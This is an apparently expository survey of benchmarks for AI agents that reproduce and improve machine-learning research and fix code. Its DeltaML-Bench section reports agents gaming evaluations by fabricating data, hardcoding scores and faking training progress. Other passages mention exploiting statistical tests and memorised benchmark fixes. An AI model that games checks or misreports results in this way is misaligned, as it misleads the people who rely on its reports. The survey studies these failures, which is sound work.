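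The 63 unchecked rewrites are more clearly the agents' fault. On one paper, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote its own version of the baseline, which scored 54.21%, while the paper reported 61.4%. The agent printed both numbers but still built the paper's method on the faulty baseline. The method scored 40.82% against a target of 65.9%. A person would probably have stopped at the baseline, because the fault had to be in code the new method would also use.

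The two stronger models made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones, in 20 cases against 43, but they measured the wrong weights or data more often, in 21 cases against 17. The releases were partly responsible, since for seven papers a released description or configuration file gave a setting that differed from the paper's.

The agent used the authors' own script in 58 of the 73 successful runs and 160 of the 299 labelled failures. The gap is partly because papers without code have no such script. Running the script unchanged would not always have been enough, since some releases had faults that changed the method being tested. The code for TAMI, a method for predicting links in a network that changes over time, accepted a setting called gamma but didn't pass it on, so the program silently used 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.9. Muse Spark 1.2 noticed and fixed this, and its five runs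 gave between 98.88% and 98.92%, compared with 98.89% in the paper.

Another repair raises doubts about the 5% margin. LayerNorm Scaling is a change to language models that should lower their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the released code the change never took effect, because the program converted the option's name to lower case and then compared it with a name in capitals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed the comparison and trained the model with and without the change:

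| Perplexity | Without the change | With the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.97 |
| Agent | 25.07 | 24.93 | 0.14 |

The run counts as a reproduction because 24.93 is within 5% of 25.76. But the paper's figure without the method, 26.73, is also within 5% of 25.76, so a match on a single number can be weak evidence for the claim behind it. The method's benefit in the reproduction was about a seventh of the published one, though one training run of each version is too little to show that the benefit is really smaller.

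### Unused computing time and cost

The agents used only 1,888 of their 10,208 available H100-hours. Much of the unused time comes from generous limits, since even a perfect SharpZO run needs less than 1% of its 8 hours. But the agents also used little of their time on the twelve papers that need the most compute. The team estimates that these experiments need about 54 hours each, or 56% of the 96-hour limit, and the agents used an average of 6.2%. Unless the estimates are far too high, most attempts on these papers can't have run the experiment at full size. Only one of these 48 attempts succeeded.

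An agent could also stop with enough time left for another run. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 39% on a set of arithmetic problems where the target was about 46%. It had tested on 200 problems, although the paper specifies 300. It considered a new run on the full set, which would have taken about 2.1 of its remaining 31 hours, but decided to report the 39%.

The attempts cost $4,835 in total, or $12.21 each. That comes to $66 per confirmed reproduction, including the cost of failed attempts. Graphics cards, priced at $2 an hour, accounted for 78% of the total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tokens cost $15 across all its runs, against $1,338 for its GPU time, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the bill. The $66 doesn't include the work of checking which attempts succeeded, which a user without RECLAIM's judge would also have to do.

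### A public challenge with 2,226 papers

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, a public event covered far more papers under much looser conditions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran it with alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers. Hugging Face's guide for participants' agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, sets the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. Participants gave an agent a paper to reproduce and published a logbook of the agent's experiments, and an automated judge gave a verdict on each claim.

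In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' own account, Abid reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). It found at least one claim false or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242.

The criterion behind the 51% is easy to meet because the organisers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. The number of claims also inflates the 23%. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of claims as falsified, and its errors were independent, a logbook covering 16 claims would have a 15% chance of containing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The average paper had three logbooks, so its chance of a false alarm would be higher.

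Small experiments are another reason to be careful with a "falsified" label. Suppose the leafnet paper claims that a new augmentation raises accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4%. An agent with little computing time trains both versions briefly, tests them on 100 photographs and finds no difference. With so few photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of two points. The gain might also appear only after longer training. The agent should therefore report that it has not tested the claim at the paper's scale.

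Small tests can also make a false claim look true. Abid reports that the problems the organisers confirmed included counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, so shorter experiments had missed them.

The scoring was meant to discourage small tests. According to Hugging Face, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a "toy-scale" reproduction one point, and anything else zero. Entrants gained nothing by favouring "falsified" over "verified", but lost points by admitting that a test was too small or its result unclear. The ranking added up points over all papers, which rewarded speed. Entrants could replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full points, so a claim marked "falsified" might have failed because of the replacement model.

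One paper proposes a way for language models to process long texts in segments. In a logbook for the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena gave ten maths problems to a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 30% right. This result has no bearing on the paper's method, but JIghomena expected it to earn two toy-scale points.

Toy-scale verdicts were rare at the top of the ranking. Someone replying to a post by ProCreations, the runner-up, recalculated the scores from the public data and found that the top entrant had submitted 363 logbooks in 19 days, with 1,770 claims verified, 160 falsified, three at toy scale and eight inconclusive. Some claims are mathematical and quick to check, but at 19 papers a day few of the experiments can have been long. The judge may therefore have accepted many small tests as full ones.

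Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told the judge not to trust a logbook's own assessment and rechecked every claimed falsification. Some of the falsifications were wrong, but others held up, including the discovery of a flawed theorem about robustness and of a paper whose code trained on a different loss function from the one in its theory. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. A "falsified" label from such an event is a good reason for a specialist to examine the paper's claim, but it does not prove the claim false.

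### Training an agent to scale experiments down

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* tries to teach an agent to design good small experiments, which are unavoidable when computing time is short. Its 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes on a seventh of a graphics card to recreate the figure. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version. A model judge scores the figure, the experiment's design, its support for the claim, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty.

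The team trained Qwen3.6-27B, one of RECLAIM's weaker models, on 242 of these tasks. The trained model, Faraday, plans the work and has GPT-5.5 write the code in Codex. The judge preferred Faraday to both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks like those Faraday had trained on. It also preferred Faraday to both on 60% of 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, which Faraday had not trained on. Faraday's average score on those 68 tasks was 6% higher than Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone.

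So a small model can improve the work of a much larger one by making the research decisions. The gain is modest, though. The same kind of judge that scored Faraday in these tests also supplied the reward in its training, so Faraday may have learned what such a judge scores highly. Researchers with doctoral training also rated Faraday above the other two agents, but only on runs where the judge had already scored it higher, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

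### Saving the procedure for the next person

An agent that reproduces a result has usually solved problems that the next agent will have to solve again. *ReproBridge* (November 2026) tests whether saving those solutions helps. An agent running Opus 5 works through a paper's official code and saves what it learned as a package of repaired code, instructions for building the environment, a script that launches each experiment, and a guide that explains every choice. A new agent, with no access to the first one's session, then tries to reproduce the results from the package.

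For one reinforcement learning paper, the package includes a fix that lets the program load old data files and a version of PyTorch that doesn't conflict with another library's use of the graphics card. Its guide specifies five random seeds and a method for averaging the scores, and includes a warning that a dataset can load as empty without an error.

The study describes a measured result Y as the sum of three terms:

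```
Y = μ + D + ε
```

Here μ is the intended experiment's average result, D is the shift caused by departing from that experiment, such as by using the wrong gamma, and ε is chance variation. Repeating a run averages out ε but doesn't change D, which the package is meant to reduce.

To estimate μ and the size of ε, five people each ran the original code on a separate server, with coding agents allowed. A result is accepted if it falls within about three standard deviations of the mean of their results, or within 1% of the mean if that range is wider. CORE-Bench has only three reference runs, so its range has to extend about five standard deviations from the mean. The two extra runs therefore allow a stricter test.

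The people's own reproduction results provide a rough human baseline, which RECLAIM lacks. They cover 1,463 published numbers from 36 ICML 2026 papers with accessible code. The published number fell within the accepted range in 1,029 cases (70.3%). In another 183, the code ran but gave a different result. Missing files or broken code prevented reproduction of 186, and the remaining 65 needed too much computing power or access that was restricted.

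The agents, which ran on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then attempted only the 1,029 numbers that people had reproduced. Their average success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the package. Individual models gained between 5.5 and 23.2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. Much of a weaker model's disadvantage therefore lay in recovering details that someone else could have written down. Removing any of the package's four parts lowered the success rate, and removing the repaired code or the environment instructions lowered it most.

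ReproBridge's 76.4% can't be compared directly with RECLAIM's 41% in the Run tier, because ReproBridge excludes every result that people failed to reproduce, provides eight H100 cards for up to 24 hours per paper, and uses different models. Even so, agents with stronger models would probably do much better on RECLAIM's Run tier than the four tested on it.

The package also cut the later agents' spending on model use by an average of 19.7%. That figure excludes the cost of building the package, which the saving from a single later reproduction may not cover. Packaging makes most sense for papers that many people will want to rerun, and the authors could do it most easily, while they still remember how they got their code to work.

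## Changing research code to beat a published result

An agent trying to beat leafnet's published 91.4% has no right answer to aim for, so it can only change the code, measure the result and try again. It should first run the released code unchanged. If that gives 91.1% on its own machine, a later version that reaches 91.4% has gained 0.3 points, which the agent would miss if it compared the result only with the paper.

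### Greedy search and tree search

The simplest method is greedy search, which always builds on the best version so far:

```
best = released code
best_score = score(train(best))
log = empty

repeat until the time runs out:
    candidate = model(best, log)         one proposed change
    result = score(train(candidate))     a crash gets the worst score
    log = log + candidate + result
    if result > best_score:
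        best = candidate
        best_score = result
```

The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ran a loop like this for about ten weeks. It saved each successful idea as a commit, a recorded change in the repository's history. When an idea failed, it undid the code changes but kept the idea in the log. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a separate evaluator produces the scores, and the agent only reads them.

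Greedy search can miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose larger photographs help leafnet only with a lower learning rate, and each change alone lowers the accuracy. Greedy search tries them one at a time, discards both and never reaches the pair. Tree search keeps the weaker versions so that the agent can return to them:

```
tree = released code

repeat until the time runs out:
    parent = version in the tree with the highest priority
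    if parent crashed:
        child = model("repair this", parent)
    else:
        child = model("improve this", parent)
    child.result = score(train(child))
    add child to the tree under parent
    update the rewards and visit counts on the path to child

return the version with the best score
```

Scaffolds differ mainly in how they set the priority. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, describe two open-source ones. AIDE stores its versions in a tree but chooses among them greedily. ML-Master uses a rule called UCT, whose usual form is:

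```
priority = average reward + c · √(ln N / n)
```

Here n is the number of times the search has visited a version, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited version A ten times with an average reward of 0.5, and version B twice with an average of 0.2. With N = 12, A's priority is 1.00 and B's is 1.31, so the search returns to B because it has visited B less often. In ML-Master, an attempt gets a positive reward only if it runs without a bug and beats the best validation score so far.

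### Many short runs or a few long ones

A fixed amount of computing time allows many quick experiments or a few thorough ones. Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is built for quick ones. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, according to the technology blog techntrek (2026). The ten-week programme used about 2,400 GPU-hours on 150 jobs, an average of about 16 GPU-hours per job.

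Short runs let an agent test more ideas, but they favour changes that help early in training. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and a good change can look poor until then. In one experiment on training small language models, Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, so it may have rejected changes that would have worked.

A common compromise is to screen ideas in short runs and confirm the promising ones at full length. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system, ImproveAnyTask, that checks its code on small samples and short training runs before full training. If leafnet takes half an hour to train, an agent with 24 hours could spend 12 of them on 144 five-minute runs. That would leave time for 24 full runs, enough to train the eight best candidates with three random seeds each.

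### Why the best of 20 versions looks better than it is

An agent that tries many versions will find some that score well by luck. Suppose it makes 20 versions of leafnet that are all exactly as good as the original, and that their accuracies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average lead of the best one over the true accuracy is:

```
lead = σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx
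```

Here σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of versions, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one of the n draws lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. For n = 20 the integral is 1.87, so the lead is 1.87 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. The agent would report about 91.96% without having improved anything. The lead grows to 0.75 points with 100 versions and 0.97 with 1,000.

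In greedy search, a lucky score also blocks later progress. Once the record is 91.96%, a change that really adds 0.3 points will score 91.7% on average. It has about a one in five chance of beating the record, so the agent will probably discard it.

The protection that takes the least compute is to retrain the winner with new seeds and ignore its original score. The agent didn't use the new seeds to choose the winner, so selection doesn't inflate their average score. Training all 20 versions with nine seeds each would cut the lead to 0.19 points, but it takes nine times as much compute.

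Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show whether a change works only on the photographs used for scoring, because every seed is scored on the same ones. Taking the final score from separate photographs (held-out data), as FML-bench does, fixes this.

### DeltaML-Bench

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, August 2026) applies the loop to the untidy code that researchers release. Its 48 tasks come from a website that linked papers to their code and results. About 380 papers from after January 2024 passed an automatic filter. Workers then spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository and kept it only if they could install it, find the data, and start training on one graphics card. This check excluded the worst repositories, though the remaining ones are still imperfect.

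The agent gets the paper, the repository, the data and the published score. It succeeds if its result is better than the published one by any amount. The team tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in two scaffolds. Modular is an ordinary loop with tools. ARG, the team's own scaffold, searches a tree of solutions, backtracks, and analyses failures before it tries again. Each task got 24 hours in total, as either four runs of up to six hours or two of up to twelve:

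| Model and scaffold | Success, 4 × 6 h | Success, 2 × 12 h | Gaming, 4 × 6 h | Gaming, 2 × 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |

ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in the six-hour runs, but it made little difference to Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also did better with the longer time limit. However, four short runs per task solved more tasks (30 of 48) than two long ones (27). If every task had been equally hard, four runs with a 33.9% success rate would have solved about 39 of the 48 at least once, so the successes must cluster in the easier tasks.

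The longer time limit can't explain all of GPT-5's improvement from 33.9% to 49.0%, because its runs in ARG averaged only 2.4 hours under the six-hour limit and 3.4 hours under the twelve-hour limit. Sonnet 4's runs in ARG averaged 0.8 hours under the twelve-hour limit.

Some of the successes may be luck. If the published score is typical, a version only as good as the baseline would beat that score about half the time. Agents could also check their score during a run. On one forecasting task, GPT-5's average improvement in the six-hour ARG runs was only 0.3%.

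The average improvement for GPT-5 in ARG was about 10%, but a few tasks account for most of it. In six of the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit, the median task showed no improvement. One of the largest gains was on summarising news articles, where the score measures overlap with a reference summary. The paper's baseline score was 27.4, and GPT-5 in ARG scored about 53 in the twelve-hour runs, an improvement of 95%. A gain that large over a published system is a good reason to check how the agent measured it.

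### How agents gamed DeltaML-Bench

The benchmark's scoring script calls an evaluation function that the agent writes, so the agent can produce a good score without a good model. Moukpe and colleagues looked for this with automatic checks of the code and training files and had a language model review each run's log.

In one run, Sonnet 4 in Modular had to predict a property of molecules with an average error below 0.065. It spent over four hours on missing packages, mismatched data shapes and training runs that timed out. Eventually even loading PyTorch made the machine hang. The agent then invented random data centred on 0.065 and reported an error of 0.0264 on it, a 59% improvement. To get past the checks, it raised its count of training batches, altered a loss value to show progress, and padded the saved model with random numbers, but the review caught the fabrication.

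In one valid run, by contrast, Sonnet 4 in ARG read the existing code for a test of drug toxicity, wrote a proper training loop and finished in nine minutes. The trained model's validation score peaked at 0.995 after five passes through the data, against a baseline of 0.97, then fell to 0.942 by the thirtieth. The agent therefore had to keep the weights from an early pass, which is normal practice but also means choosing the best of several scores.

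The team sorted 45 of the flagged runs by method, and some runs used more than one. In 23 runs, the agent replaced the real data with made-up data, in 15 it swapped the required model for a trivial one, and in 12 it wrote the desired score directly into the code.

Technical failures had occurred in 89% of gaming runs. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate for runs without gaming, since failures are common in this work. The zeros for ARG don't show that tree search prevents gaming, because the team didn't test which part of ARG made the difference and doesn't know how much gaming its checks miss.

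The success rates may also include some gamed runs. On one industrial defect detection task, the detailed results list all four of Sonnet 4's six-hour Modular runs as both successful and gamed, with an average improvement of zero. If the benchmark counts such runs as successes, the Modular rates in the table are too high.

### RE-Bench, MLE-bench and wasted computing time

Two older benchmarks test the same loop on cleaner problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes both as tests that a program can score. One of them, RE-Bench, has seven research engineering problems, such as making code for a graphics card run faster, and compares agents with human experts under the same time limits. In its first results, from November 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours. With eight hours the experts were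 slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents.

MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agent starts with the data and a description but no existing repository, and it earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. In October 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview running in the AIDE scaffold, won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. That result is two years old, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

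Au and colleagues used nine competitions of this kind to study how agents waste computing time. They ran AIDE and ML-Master with a small model, GPT-5-mini, ten times on each competition, with two hours per run. Both scaffolds pass a crash's error message only to the attempt that repairs it, so other branches of the tree hit the same bug again. One such bug came from using an option that a decision-tree package no longer accepted.

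To remedy this, the scaffold showed the model a shared list of past crashes and their fixes before every attempt. In AIDE, repeats fell from 46% to 7.8% of bug encounters. All 90 runs produced a valid result, up from 73, and 38 would have placed in the top 10% of human entries, up from 22. In ML-Master, the number of top-10% results rose from 18 to 29.

The agents also stopped early instead of using spare time to tune settings such as the learning rate. Au and colleagues report gains of up to 0.388 from instructions to tune more. On the competition with the largest gain, four of AIDE's ten original runs had failed, and the rest scored 0.969. If a failed run counts as zero, the original average is 0.581, and the whole gain comes from avoiding failures. The same arithmetic accounts for the gain of 0.218 on another competition. The instructions clearly made the agents more reliable, but these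 two results are not evidence that better tuning produced better models.

A third form of waste was repeated work on a branch that kept failing. To avoid it, the team made the search return to where the error first appeared and choose among the alternatives by Thompson sampling. Each alternative starts with two numbers, α = β = 1. After an attempt with reward r, between 0 and 1, α grows by r and β by 1 − r. The search draws a random number from each alternative's Beta(α, β) distribution and follows the highest draw. A branch that fails repeatedly gets mostly low draws, while a new branch still has a fair chance of being chosen.

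### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, an important part of AI development in which further training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In each run, an agent gets one of four small raw models, one of seven target tests, and ten hours on one H100 graphics card, but no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test's answers or submit someone else's finished model, and a run that breaks these rules gets the raw model's score.

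In March 2026, the best agent was Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. But the raw models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so the agent's training gained only about five points over this prompting.

Agents did best on a test of function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for another program. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google trained its version to be a general assistant, though, while the agent had to raise only one score.

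In one run, Opus 4.5 lost more than half its available time because it didn't start with a short trial to measure training speed. It was training Gemma-3-4B to write short programs, and its first training attempt used 203,178 examples. That attempt timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. A final attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, up from zero before training.

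Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the four raw models, Qwen3-4B:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw Qwen3-4B | 4.5% |
| Trained by GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.5% |
| Trained by Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 30.8% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.5% |
| Official version | 44.8% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths of the gap between the raw model and the official one, but results varied widely between tests. Its models beat the official one at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored 13.6% against 49.2% on creative writing. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several scaffolds that can raise scores further by organising the search for data or by making the agent follow explicit steps for planning, training and evaluation.

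### Autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun

In autoresearch, the agent tries to make a small language model better at predicting text it wasn't trained on. The agent may edit only the file that trains the model. It can't install packages or change how the program loads data or measures the result. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. This speedup is much better evidence than the scores from the search, because the agent had not searched on the larger model.

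The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a similar goal. In one track, people compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. They may change the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and related settings, but not the model or the data.

Prime Intellect, which builds tools for AI research, gave this task to two agents for two weeks in spring 2026 and reported the results in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 graphics cards. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

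Claude Code and Codex had a lot of help. Both could read the methods that human contestants had published, and the best results used several of them. The company also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In its first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept deciding that it had finished. Codex almost never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

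Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a stricter test from August 2026, with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human claim had by then reached 2,600:

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap to human record | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
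| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

No agent matched the human record this time. GPT-5.5 did far worse than in the spring, probably because it lacked the published methods and had much less computing time. Fable 5's 2,726 steps would have easily beaten the spring's human baseline, but its training data may have included some of the methods behind later human records.

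The contest's rules are designed to prevent lucky results from counting as records. To claim a record, an agent must train its version with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, slightly below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates the chance of passing by luck alone at about one in a thousand. It added such rules because models in earlier experiments had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

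The models' results are still inflated because the company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which suggests that the best of three runs beats the average by about 40 steps. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is therefore meaningless, but Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps is probably real.

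The models mostly proposed the same ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a bad result on one seed, or attributed a crash to the idea when their own bug had caused it. Stronger models reran tests with borderline results and later retried rejected ideas, since a change that did nothing earlier can help once the rest of the recipe is different. When Fable 5 ran out of useful single changes, it tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together, which a simple greedy search would have missed.

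Many agents discovered that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics cards don't repeat every calculation exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent can therefore detect smaller differences between two versions of the code by running both on the same seed, without extra compute.

### Why a fixed metric suits agents

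With a fixed metric, agents do not have to make the judgements they make badly. Agents often stop early or test the wrong thing when they rerun or reimplement a paper, and nothing in the task corrects them. In the speedrun, every experiment ends with a number that shows whether the change helped, and a bad idea wastes one run. An agent can also repeat the process thousands of times, which few people would have the patience to do.

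Knowing many existing methods, as language models do, also helps improve a metric. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. In four of five runs, Fable started with small images and enlarged them during training. This technique was standard in similar contests with larger images, but no public entry in this one had used it.

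Agents do much worse when the task demands a new idea. In one session in spring 2026, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method either. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or a result of the contest, in which combining known methods works well. Much research has no fixed metric, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't choose good hypotheses or recognise when to start over by trying to raise a score.

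## Changing software that other people maintain

An agent scored only on leafnet's accuracy can leave the code untidy. Suppose instead that hundreds of researchers use leafnet and a small team maintains it. A change then has to pass the project's existing tests, follow its conventions for names, formatting and new tests, and satisfy a maintainer, who will have to work with the code long after the agent has finished.

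On GitHub, a user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue. Someone proposes a solution in a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it, which adds the change to the project, or sends it back. Many tests of how well coding agents do this work reuse issues that people have already resolved.

### How an issue becomes a test

Suppose a user reports that evaluate.py crashes when the photograph folder is empty. A contributor fixes the crash and adds a test that runs the script on an empty folder. Once the maintainers have merged the fix, a benchmark can turn it into a task:

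```
the agent gets:
    the repository as it stood just before the fix
    the text of the issue

the agent does not see:
    the fix that the maintainers merged
    tests that fail before the fix and pass after it
    tests that pass both before and after it
```

In SWE-bench, the agent changes the code, and the benchmark then runs two groups of tests. The tests that failed before the change check whether the agent fixed the bug, and the tests that already passed check whether it broke something else. The agent succeeds only if all of them pass.

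This grading is easy to run and repeatable, but it produces false positives, where a bad change passes because the tests cover too little. For example, an agent could make evaluate.py misleadingly report 0% accuracy for an empty folder, and a test that only checks for a crash would still pass. It also produces false negatives, where a good change fails because the tests require something arbitrary. If the test expects the message "No photographs found", an agent that prints "The folder is empty" fails, even though the issue didn't specify the wording.

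### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

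At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138, was that the tests required details a correct solution didn't need. In one such problem, the task is to add type hints to the diagrams that the tool pylint draws. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, so a solution that gives the function a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics package SymPy had fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

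OpenAI examined only problems that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. An agent that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would then score 83.6%, so a leading score of 80.9% left little room for real improvement.

A model can still pass a faulty problem if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the best score. In one, the tests check for an option named edit_only, which the description doesn't require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added this option around version 4.1.

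OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced fixes or descriptions that must have been in their training data. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced the task and its fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the most striking cases for leaks. These examples don't show how many points prior exposure adds to a typical score.

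OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete fix. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that by June 2026, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 69.2% and GPT-5.5 58.6%. These scores were still clearly separated, but Fable 5's was already near the level at which OpenAI had begun to doubt SWE-bench Verified.

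### Bugs in scientific software

Only one of SWE-bench's 12 projects, the astronomy package Astropy, is scientific. *AInsteinBench* (2025), from ByteDance and Princeton University, takes its 244 tasks from six widely used scientific codebases. They are PySCF (quantum chemistry), Qiskit (quantum computing), OpenMM (molecular simulation), RDKit (chemical structures), AMReX (fluid dynamics) and the Einstein Toolkit (relativity).

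Each project the team chose had to be a standard tool in its field, with active maintainers and tests that run without outside data. Together, the projects had to cover different sciences and programming languages. From these projects the team took merged pull requests that fixed a clearly defined scientific or numerical bug and came with tests that exposed it. For the Einstein Toolkit, the team also removed whole components and had agents write them again.

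Specialists then tried to prevent the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. When tests called a new function by name, the team added the function's name and inputs to the task description. Reviewers strengthened tests that a superficial fix could pass and removed checks that only one solution would satisfy. For example, one test limited the number of iterations so strictly that it rejected valid fixes.

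All the models ran in the same scaffold. These results are from December 2025:

| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks | Qiskit tasks | RDKit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.0% | 30.2% | 67.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.8% | 17.0% | 62.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.0% | 20.8% | 63.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 35.4% | 13.2% | 54.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 5.7% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

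Opus 4.5's overall lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about three tasks, so it means little. The differences between projects are much larger. Many RDKit tasks depend on the three-dimensional shape of a molecule, which the models handled badly. AMReX was also hard, perhaps because a typical fix there involves five files that have to be consistent with each other.

The best models usually opened the right files, and their mistakes came in the code they then wrote. In one relativity task, the agent's code had the right structure but mishandled a limit and left out an absolute value. Correcting two lines made the simulation accurate. In another task, the agent's fix failed to conserve the number of electrons when that number was odd. A programmer without the scientific background could easily approve such code, because it runs and looks sensible.

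Most successful runs finished within 20 to 60 steps, and longer runs mostly failed. The study suggests that agents rarely recover from a bad start. But hard tasks also take more steps, so the pattern doesn't prove that an agent should give up after 60 steps.

These scores are a year old, and newer models would probably do much better. The benchmark excludes projects with few tests, as well as changes that need graphics cards or long simulations, which leaves out a lot of research code.

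### Changes that a maintainer would merge

Maintainers can reject a change even if it passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For FrontierCode, more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

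The developers also wrote a rubric for each task and marked some of its items as blockers, meaning faults that would stop them from merging the change. The score for one attempt is:

```
score = 0                                       if any blocker fails
score = weighted share of rubric items passed   otherwise
```

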